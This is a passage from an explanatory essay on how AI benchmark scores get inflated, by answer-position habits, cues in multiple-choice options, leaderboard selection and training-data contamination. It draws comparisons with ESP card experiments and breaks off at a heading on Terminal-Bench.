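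Because the subjects saw each answer, they could have benefited from the shortage of repeats without knowing anything about the generator. Someone who felt that a card would not come up twice in a row, and so never guessed the previous card, would have averaged about 534 hits. That accounts for only 34 of the 222 extra hits, although the generator may have had other patterns that subjects could learn. The mathematicians compared the experiment to one performed in a dirty test tube, but accepted that ESP might be responsible for some of the excess.

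Tart had noticed irregularities in the digits, and suggested in lectures that strongly psychic subjects had influenced the generator with their minds. The 90-second test counts against this, since the same pattern appeared with no subject present. Still, Tart was unusually open: he handed over his data, planned a repeat with a published table of random numbers, and described in his book another way the answers could have leaked. The sender decided when to start each trial, so a sender who had agreed on a code with the subject could have signalled the digit by the length of the wait. Tart thought this unlikely but said that future experiments should prevent it.

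### From guessing habits to position habits

Guessing habits can distort a result even without feedback. In an experiment run by Zenith Radio, listeners posted their guesses at a random sequence of playing cards, and the number of hits was highly significant, assuming everyone guessed at random. Diaconis calls this significance largely a statistical artefact, because people's guesses are far from random. If thousands of listeners favour the same sequence and the cards happen to match it, their hits all come from one coincidence and shouldn't be counted as separate successes.

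Language models have similar habits, especially when they do not know the answer. A position habit, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, raises a model's score if the answer key happens to favour the same place. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured this by showing models only the options from four-option questions in the Ukrainian examination for appeal-court judges. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2%. On some 7,900 questions, that is more than eight standard deviations above the chance level of 25%, so it looks as if the model had recognised correct options.

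In fact it answered A on 92% of the questions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is in this place | 29.0% | 24.5% | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B picks this place | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each column and adding the results gives the score that the habit alone would earn. Ovcharov puts it at 28.7%, which leaves an excess of half a percentage point. Like skill scoring, the calculation subtracts what this pattern of guesses would earn without the ability under test. In a card experiment, *p*ᵢ follows from the make-up of the pack, whereas Ovcharov had to estimate each model's habit from its answers.

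A position habit does not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, chose D on 42% of the questions, but D was the least common position for the correct answer. Guessing with this habit alone would have scored 23.8%, slightly less than chance.

### Forcing the answer into each position

The tester can also remove the effect of the habit by moving the correct option. Ovcharov asked each question four times, moving the correct option from A to B, C and then D while keeping the wrong options in the same order.

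Let *q*_A be the share of questions on which a model picks A, and define *q*_B, *q*_C and *q*_D in the same way. If the model ignores what the options say, moving the correct one to A does not affect its choice, so it is right exactly when it picks A. Its accuracy is then *q*_A. The same holds for the other places, and since the model always picks one of the four,

*q*_A + *q*_B + *q*_C + *q*_D = 1

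The mean of the four accuracies is therefore 25%, the chance level, however strongly the model favors one position. If Llama 3.1 8B ignored the options, it would score 92% with the correct answer at A, 0% at B, 7% at C and 1% at D. These scores add up to 100%, so they average 25%.

Ovcharov ran the forced-position test on three other models, using 400 questions. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the correct option was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Its accuracy across the four positions averaged 35.7%, above the 25% expected by chance, so it was also getting information from the options themselves, which the next section covers. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is consistent with chance.

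An ESP pack is similarly protected because it holds five of each symbol, so a subject who favors stars gains nothing on average by calling them more often. A benchmark has the same protection if the correct answer appears equally often in each position, but many answer keys, like the Ukrainian one, are uneven.

### Reordering the options

Ovcharov hid the questions, so the models had to guess when the options gave them no information. In an ordinary benchmark the model sees the question, and the effect of order depends on how often it still has to guess. In 2024 Zheng and colleagues found that language models tended to choose options in particular positions, and traced much of this to the labels A, B, C and D. The same year, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which summarises both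 studies, they suspected that order matters most when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices.

More capable models are much less affected by option order on questions they find easy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test, shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score from 98.7% to 97.4% on a 77-question test, a difference of one question. On a set of 1,037 questions, shuffling changed whether leading models answered correctly on 0.5% to 6.2% of them. For small models the figure was 25% to 30%, but answers changed from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, so their overall scores hardly moved.

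The leading models may still have position habits that rarely show, because a model that knows nearly all the answers seldom has to guess. *Bits or permutations?* also describes a 2026 study by Tamba, who tried every order of the options on four models and could detect a position habit only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Sonnet 4.6, also a recent model, showed its strong preference for D when Ovcharov removed the questions.

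Ovcharov's results also cast doubt on the labels as the main cause. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option about 9% of the time whether he labelled the options with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or numbers. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which ranged from 31% of the time with numbers to 48% with Cyrillic letters.

However, a model can stick to the same wrong answer whatever order the options are in, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) measures the "flip rate", the share of questions on which a model's choice changes as the options rotate through the list. In one experiment, asking the questions in two stages substantially lowered a GPT model's flip rate without clearly raising its accuracy.

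### Punctuation and wording

Changing a prompt's formatting can change a score even when the meaning stays the same. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives examples such as "Answers" versus "ANSWERS" and "A." versus "A)". The largest effects come from older models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found that formatting could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. The largest shift for GPT-3.5 was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4.

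Recent measurements are often much smaller. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about images, Gemma-3 scored between 76.6% and 78.1% across 16 combinations of label and punctuation. When Ovcharov tried five wordings of the instructions with the questions visible, GPT-5.6's score moved by half a percentage point and Nova Pro's by 3.7. But *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports sensitivities from almost nothing to larger than the average score itself. Part of this sensitivity arises because a model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not accept.

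Small shifts still matter when models have similar scores. In the image test, Qwen-2.5-VL led the runner-up by 0.1 to 3.8 points, depending on the format.

Formatting inflates a score when a tester tries several formats and reports only the best, which is the same problem as the multiple analyses Hyman found in the ganzfeld studies. It is not usually a leak like a reflected card, because a bracket in place of a full stop gives a model no information about which option is correct.

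### A leaderboard gives feedback to developers

Developers learn something each time they submit a version of their model to a benchmark and see its score, even though the model itself usually learns nothing between one question and the next. Suppose a leaderboard keeps its answer key secret but reports the exact number of correct answers. A developer could change the answer to one four-option question from A to B and resubmit. If the score rises, B is correct, and if it falls, A is correct. If it stays the same, the answer is C or D, and submitting C shows which, so two extra submissions per question are enough to recover the whole key.

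Most developers do nothing so crude, and many leaderboards limit submissions. A more realistic concern is that developers submit many versions and publish the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a popular site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that had its own models on the site. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions while preparing to release Llama 4.

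Choosing the highest of several noisy scores selects for luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, private testing raised the best score by more, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

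The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It adds that any developer could test several versions, and estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and argues that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

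That objection is sound for the simulation, since a developer who picks a genuinely better version has not inflated its score. But the gap between the identical copies was noise, which a developer exploits by publishing only the highest score. The reported margins of about 20 points suggest a standard error of roughly 11. With that much noise, the better of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. LMArena's smaller figure is plausible for scores based on more votes.

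Fresh votes reduce the error because they come after the selection, so the earlier luck doesn't affect them. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 should roughly halve the error. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This addresses luck but not the unpublished results. If companies can quietly withdraw their weaker versions, readers never learn how many attempts a high score took. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply had skipped over this point.

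Developers can also learn what Arena's users ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site. As the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model instead of people to judge answers, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. Commercial interest in such feedback is considerable. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

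Luck can inflate the top score even if every developer submits only once, because the model in first place was probably luckier than average. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the results. Their corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

Leaderboard operators can try to prevent inflated scores by revealing less, for example by announcing a score only when it beats the previous record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports simulated attacks on four sets of benchmark results in which the attacker still gained an undeserved lead when only record totals were announced. Adding scores for individual tasks increased the inflation, making it more than three times as large on one of the four. Card subjects also gain from extra detail, averaging 8.65 hits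 when they see the card after each guess but 6.63 when they hear only "right" or "wrong".

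## Can a model pick the right option without reading the question?

In the forced-position test, Sonnet 4.6 got some information about the answers from the options alone. Researchers measure this kind of leak with an options-only test, in which they show the model the options without the question and ask which is most likely correct. Once they correct for the model's position habits, any score clearly above chance comes either from the options or from the model's memory of the test.

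A ganzfeld experimenter could run a similar check by asking someone who took no part in the session to pick the sender's picture from the four. If outsiders were right in clearly more than a quarter of sessions, something about the picture, such as a smudge, would be revealing it.

### From hidden premises to hidden questions

The idea comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar in the street", then "A man is making music" follows and "Nobody is outdoors" contradicts it. In principle, answering requires reading both sentences.

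In 2018 two teams, one led by Suchin Gururangan and the other by Adam Poliak, hid the premise and found that models could still exploit patterns in the hypothesis. For example, a person asked to write a contradiction may often use a word like "nobody", and a model can learn to associate that word with contradictions. Researchers call the score from the hypothesis alone a hypothesis-only baseline.

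In 2024 Nishant Balepur and two colleagues tried the method with large language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. According to Ovcharov, the models did better in 11 of 12 comparisons than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

### An item with recognisably wrong options

Ovcharov gives an example from the Ukrainian examination for appeal-court judges. With the question hidden, a model sees only these options (translated here):

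- A. Exercise property rights in protected intellectual property
- B. Dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name
- C. Perform minor everyday transactions
- D. Perform various everyday transactions

Options C and D differ by one word, which suggests that the examiner wrote one by altering the other. C's phrase "minor everyday transactions" comes from the Ukrainian Civil Code, while D's "various everyday transactions" is not legal language. Option A also misstates the code, which mentions personal non-property rights in this context, not property rights. A reader who notices both slips can eliminate A and D and has an even chance of picking the right answer from B and C. The hidden question asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and the answer is C.

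This reasoning requires some knowledge of Ukrainian law, but other items need no knowledge of their subject. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemistry example in which nine of the ten options are values in joules per kelvin and the correct one is a zero without a unit.

### The judges' examination without its questions

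Ovcharov built a benchmark called UA-JudgeExam from 11,990 of these four-option questions, which the Ukrainian authorities had published with their answer key in July 2024. He first tested some simple strategies. Always choosing A scored 28.9%, choosing the longest option 27.8%, and choosing the option with the most words 30.1%. He also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the opening words of each option, in case examiners had copied the right answers and invented the wrong ones. The search singled out one option in only a fifth of the questions and was right in about two-thirds of those, so it scored 12.8% overall.

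He then showed the options to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in eight random orders per question. Haiku chose correctly 38.3% of the time. By the formula in the first section, that is equivalent to knowing about 18% of the answers and guessing the rest.

The leak was concentrated in a minority of questions. Haiku picked the right option in all eight orders on 1,419 questions, or 11.8% of the total. A guesser has one chance in 65,536 of doing this on a question, so the expected number from guessing is 0.2 in the whole set. Some of the random orders were repeats, so the eight trials were less independent, but allowing for this raises the expected number only to 0.7.

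At the other extreme, Haiku picked a wrong option every time on 3,517 questions, about three times as many as guessing would produce. The options misled it on these questions as consistently as they helped it on the other group.

Ovcharov concludes that Haiku was recognising plausible law, not quotations from statutes. He did not give the options to human lawyers, so it is unclear whether they could do the same.

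### Removing the questions a model can guess

An obvious fix is to remove the questions that leak. Ovcharov dropped every question that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. Someone guessing at random would do that well on only 2.7% of questions. Haiku's options-only score on the remaining 8,128 questions was 20.4%. Such a filter should produce a score below chance, because it keeps the questions whose wrong options attracted Haiku.

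The remaining questions still leaked to more capable models:

| Model | Options-only score | Excess over position habit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 8.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for the filter) | 20.4% | −4.3 |

The other 14 models that Ovcharov tested scored within about three points of what they would get just by favoring certain answer positions as they usually do. GPT-5.6 scored as if it knew 35% of the answers and guessed the rest. With the questions visible, it scored about 96%.

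The filter had removed real leaks. On a sample of 200 discarded questions, eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always answers A. But the filter could remove only the leaks that Haiku could use. Similarly, if an experimenter threw out every ESP card that one subject could read from the back, a subject with sharper eyesight might still be able to read some of the remaining cards.

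Ovcharov found no sign that models did better on questions whose wording they could recall, which is evidence against another possible explanation, memory of the published questions. Longer reasoning also seems to make little difference to options-only scores. When he told Sonnet 4.6 to work step by step, its options-only score rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a change small enough to be chance, while its score with the questions visible rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored no better than chance on the options alone.

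The study covers one set of questions and one filtering model, so it does not prove that every filter would fail this way. Ovcharov suggests filtering with several models from different companies, though this would remove more questions. He also conjectures that filters built with today's models will not work against later ones.

### Replacing the wrong options

Ovcharov also tried keeping the questions and replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions from the same branch of law, matched for type and length. Every option then contained real law, so a model could no longer reject the ones that sounded false.

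On 197 questions, Sonnet 4.6's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov had chosen replacements that resembled the question, which made the three wrong options similar to one another and the right one the odd one out. Sonnet presumably tended to pick options that resembled the others. When he chose replacements that resembled the right answer instead, the pattern reversed. He found no rule that brought the score to 25%.

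A score below chance also indicates a leak, since a test-taker who knows how the options mislead can do the opposite. The simplest way to exploit the rewritten set is to reject Sonnet's choice and guess among the other three options. That would be right about 28% of the time, compared with Sonnet's 38.6% on the original options, so Ovcharov's claim that the rewritten set is as exploitable as the original is too strong for this method. A model that had learned to look for the odd one out might do considerably better.

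Having a model write new wrong options carries a different risk, because the model may later recognise its own writing. Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.1% on 113 questions when it had written the wrong options and 27.4% with the original human-written ones, but the sample is too small to establish the effect.

### Why LEXam did not leak

The same test found no leak in LEXam, a benchmark drawn from Swiss university law exams. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option questions when shown only the options. With the questions visible, they scored 64.2% and 80.8%.

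Ovcharov attributes this to the format. Each LEXam question contains a numbered list of legal statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". Without the list, "i and iii" means nothing, so a model has nothing to recognise. The longest LEXam option has 33 characters, while most of the Ukrainian options are longer and make sense by themselves.

ESP card tests have the same protection, because the subject chooses from the same five symbols on every trial and the list of options cannot reveal the target. Ganzfeld pictures are more like the Ukrainian options, because each set is different and one of its pictures may carry a mark.

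### Options-only scores on other benchmarks

Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items left out of that training. The last column of the table below, calculated from their results with the first section's formula, gives the share of answers a test-taker would have to know, while guessing the rest, to reach the same score.

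| Benchmark | Content | Chance level | Options-only score | Equivalent share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Examination questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU with more options | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | Endings to everyday descriptions | 25% | 87% | 83% |
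| GoldenSwag | Corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% | 46% |

On MMMU-Pro the model saw neither the question nor the image.

These scores show how much information the options contain, which may be more than an ordinary model uses. Training let Qwen3-4B learn the habits of whoever wrote the options. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro instead of 41%.

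Some benchmarks in the table were attempts to fix earlier ones. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, which lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score went up slightly. GoldenSwag selected HellaSwag questions that leaked less when a model was only prompted with the options. But the trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so a filter again failed against a stronger test-taker than the one it was built for.

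Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out earned a high score on TruthfulQA's original four-option questions. Each question in the revised version has one true option and one false one, so there is no odd one out, but the trained model could still tell them apart 83% of the time.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In answer matching, the model under test receives only the question and writes an answer in its own words. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the correct one. This is easier than judging an answer without a key, because the second model does not have to solve the problem.

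The researchers first tried answer matching on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured how well each scoring method agreed with the program, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a very small matching model. A multiple-choice version of the same problems scored only 0.26, mostly because a model could get credit without being able to produce the right answer itself. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

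Without the answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 percentage points, the best model scored 60%, and the rankings of several models changed. Cues in the options may not account for the whole drop, because lucky guesses could explain about 10 points of it. A model that could answer 60% of the questions and guessed the rest from four options would score about 70%.

Answer matching costs no more to run than multiple choice, according to Chandak and colleagues, because models write shorter answers when there are no options to consider. Its main drawback is that many questions have to be dropped. "Which of the following is correct?" can't be answered without the options, and many other questions have several acceptable answers. Of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, only 5,500 passed a first check, and human graders then kept 493 of a sample of 800. The remaining set had a higher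 proportion of science and mathematics questions, and far fewer on law, psychology and history.

The matching model may also make mistakes that a test-taker can exploit, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting a multiple-choice score as well, so that an unusually high score on answer matching alone would raise suspicion.

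*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes answer pooling, a newer method that keeps the options but shares them among several questions. The pool includes the correct answers to the other questions, so a plausible statement may still be the wrong choice. In a trial with QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark, models only occasionally chose the extra options. Each question's own four options made up a fifth of the pool, but models chose one of those four 82% to 97% of the time.

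### Inferring the missing question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) question whether options-only success is a flaw, arguing that a model may succeed by using abilities the test is meant to measure. They tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. Every model scored well above chance on the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

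To find out how models pick the right option without seeing the question, researchers have studied reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. One study sorted 180 of these options-only traces from ARC by strategy. In some, the models used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns among the options or tried to infer the missing question.

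One set of options was oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. It chose trees on the grounds that the renewable resource was the more likely answer on a school test.

When a trace on ARC contained a guess at the missing question, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes but 9% of failures. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that an options-only score cannot by itself show that a benchmark or a model is flawed.

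These figures show that correct guesses about the question are associated with correct answers, but not that the guess came first. In the example, the model first identified which options stood out and then proposed questions to fit them. A model that always picked the odd one out and then invented a question to fit it would also match the original question more often when its pick was right. Answers were also correct about as often in traces where the model tried to infer the question as in traces where it did not.

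The traces may also misrepresent how the models reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 could identify the option a model had chosen from its trace more than 90% of the time, so the traces were at least consistent with the answers. But a model can make up a consistent explanation after choosing, and they treat the traces only as "soft evidence". They also could not rule out that some models had memorized the questions, although no guessed question matched the original word for word.

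### What the item still measures

If the traces are broadly accurate, they are good evidence against the claim that a model that succeeds without the question must lack the ability being tested. A model that infers that the question is about renewable resources, and then picks trees, is using the fact that trees are renewable.

They are a weaker reply to the claim that the score is too high. The options supply information that a person asking the same question outside a test would not provide, so using them cleverly is a different ability from answering the question. Chandak and colleagues give an MMLU-Pro question that DeepSeek V3 got right with the options and wrong without them.

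Whether the options leak therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Recognising "minor everyday transactions" as a phrase from the Civil Code is evidence of legal knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a model can apply the law to a case. ESP experiments avoid this ambiguity because ESP by definition excludes ordinary inference, so a subject who deduces the next card has not shown ESP.

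A high options-only score also does not prove that a model relies on the options when it can read the question. Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger likewise argued in 2022 that natural language inference models that can succeed without the premise may still use it when they have it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, models scored much higher on ARC and MMLU with the question than without it, so the options cannot fully explain those scores. But when GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA without reasoning first, they scored almost as well without the question as with it, so their scores with the question may have come largely from the options. The question made more difference when they reasoned first.

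### Counting only the shallow shortcuts

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shallow shortcuts from successful inference of the missing question. Three leading models answered from the options alone and guessed the question. One of them, GPT-5, also judged whether each guess matched the original. A question counted as having a shortcut only if a majority of the models found the right option without inferring the question.

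Under this rule, only 6% of TruthfulQA questions had a shortcut, even though the options-only score was 83%. The rate was 12% on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 23% on SocialIQA (a test of social common sense), and 31% on HellaSwag. Removing the questions with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

The rule probably counts some lucky guesses as shortcuts. If three models guessed independently, a majority would be right on about 16% of four-option questions, so luck could account for much of the MMLU rate, but not the HellaSwag rate. The rule may also miss real shortcuts, since a model can find the odd one out among the options and then infer the question from it. The judge, GPT-5, also adds error, since it agreed with human annotators on 82% of the questions used to check it.

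An unchanged ranking is reassuring for someone choosing between those ten models. It is weaker evidence of how well any of them would answer without options, because a leak that helps every model equally raises all the scores without changing their order.

*BenchMarker* also applies 19 rules that teachers use for writing exams. Several would prevent cues, such as the rules that options should be similar in length and grammar and that every wrong option should be plausible. Balepur and colleagues had shown how such a rule can help, using a question that asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates an exothermic reaction. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After they replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the bottle.

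The rules can conflict with other ways of preventing leaks. One rule forbids options that combine several items, which is the format that protected LEXam. Repairs can also introduce new errors, as happened in 56% of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-5.2 rewrote to remove the errors found by *BenchMarker*.

For benchmarks whose options make sense without the question, Ovcharov recommends the simpler step of publishing each model's ordinary score alongside its options-only score, corrected for the model's tendency to favor certain answer positions.

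## How can we tell a remembered answer from a worked-out one?

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have been trained on the whole item. If so, it may still produce the answer when a tester hides the question, shuffles the options and disconnects the internet, because the leak happened months before the test.

Most of the methods below check whether a model has seen a test, which does not show how much its score gained. Only a few measure that gain.

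### How test questions enter training data

The simplest way for a test question to enter a model's training data is as a verbatim copy from a public website. Developers try to remove such copies by searching the data for n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) that also occur in the test. This search finds copied questions but usually misses rephrased or translated ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists other material that can slip through, including fragments of solutions, discussions of a problem and text written by other models.

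Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and that text can contain rephrased test questions. Arena, which runs the leaderboard described earlier, found one in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples that a GPT model had generated.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines how common rephrased benchmark questions are in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and looked for the closest matches to benchmark questions. They searched 1% of the main training data and all the data from later stages. They found a text with equivalent content for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark.

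Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and they think the copies probably caused the rise. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so ordinary improvement could also explain the later rise.

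In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, scores rose by about 20% on both halves, and rephrased copies raised them as much as exact ones. Scores on related benchmarks usually did not improve. The model had become better at one kind of test question but not at reasoning in general, which the researchers call shallow generalisation. A model can therefore answer a question it has not seen, without relying on memory, and the answer can still be a poor sign of its general ability.

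### GPQA questions in a German model

Soofi S, an open German and English model, was trained on rephrased test questions because of a mislabelled file. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed the mistake in a July 2026 revision of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

Many benchmarks include both training questions, which developers may use, and test questions. The Soofi team built a dataset of rephrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has no training questions, but the website that hosts it labels its only file "train" by default. The team's program selected files by label, so it rephrased GPQA's test questions in English and German and added them to the training data.

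The team tracked the model's scores during training and noticed nothing odd. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the benchmark, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. That gain of 11.1 points was between those on two other benchmarks, MMLU-STEM (9.0) and HumanEval (18.3). Outsiders found the questions in the dataset only because the team had published it.

Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages without them. They say the model's other rankings did not change. They found the same error with three more benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

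The team now checks every dataset against a list of permitted files and searches the final training data for n-grams from its tests. The list should prevent the same mistake, but the n-gram search would probably have missed these questions because a program had rephrased them.

### Familiar text

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in the model. One possible sign is unusually low loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text:

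loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word *i* | the words before it)

*N* is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that models use. A model that has memorised a question gives each successive token a high probability, so the loss is low. But the loss is also low on simple or formulaic text that the model has never seen. Comparing the loss on the test with the loss on new text helps distinguish the two cases, provided the texts are similar.

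A tester can also show the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. An exact continuation suggests memory, especially if it contains arbitrary names and numbers. But the model may be able to guess a short or conventional ending from the first half. Qin, Xie and colleagues make this objection in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) and also warn that low loss does not necessarily mean memorisation.

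A negative result is weak evidence too. A model may give a remembered answer without being able to reproduce the question's wording, and later training can hide the signs of exposure.

### The published order

In 2024 Oren and colleagues introduced a test with its own chance level, based on the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other.

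The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in the published order, then repeats the calculation for, say, 99 random orders. If the published order is the most probable of the 100, the p-value is 1/100. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) describes such tests as having exact guarantees against false positives. The shuffled files serve the same purpose as the packs that Rhine cut and rechecked against Pearce's calls.

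The guarantee fails if the order of the questions is not arbitrary. Authors may list questions by topic or from easy to hard, and a model could assign that order a higher probability than others without having seen it. The test can also miss contamination if the training data contained the questions in a different order or in other words. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the file, but not how many of its answers come from memory.

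### New questions and altered tasks

If a model has memorised a benchmark, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* describes a study that tested this with Qwen2.5. The model had made large gains on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, but the training methods behind those gains failed on newly created problems. The researchers concluded that contamination explained most of the progress.

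The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, or the drop in score may only reflect the difference in difficulty. Like the higher hit rate on reused ganzfeld clips, a drop could come from a leak or from other causes. After practising on some questions from a benchmark, Olmo 3 improved on others it had not seen, so scores on new questions that closely imitate a benchmark could also be inflated.

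Altering existing tasks keeps more of the test the same. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for programming agents, and updates the tests to match. One change, for example, is to require lowercase filenames. According to Qin and colleagues, the scores of many agents fell sharply. They repeated the comparison with two models:

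| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original tasks | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Score on the altered tasks | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop in percentage points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the models to familiar benchmarks. They call this benchmaxxing, and use benchleaking only when the test items were in the training data. The drops in score fit that explanation, but the altered tasks could also be harder. Testing a model known to have had no contact with DeepSWE would help decide between the two explanations, because its score should hardly change if the altered tasks are equally difficult.

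Song and colleagues altered questions in a way that should never help a model answer them. Several copies of a model each deleted parts of a multiple-choice question, rewrote it and added irrelevant text, and another copy answered from their combined output. Many models scored higher in some of these conditions than when a single copy passed on the full question. Song and colleagues think the fragments led the models to recall the benchmark. A simpler explanation may be that several copies working on the same question helped each other. With only 100 questions, some of the differences may also be chance.

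### Hidden rules in Terminal-Bench

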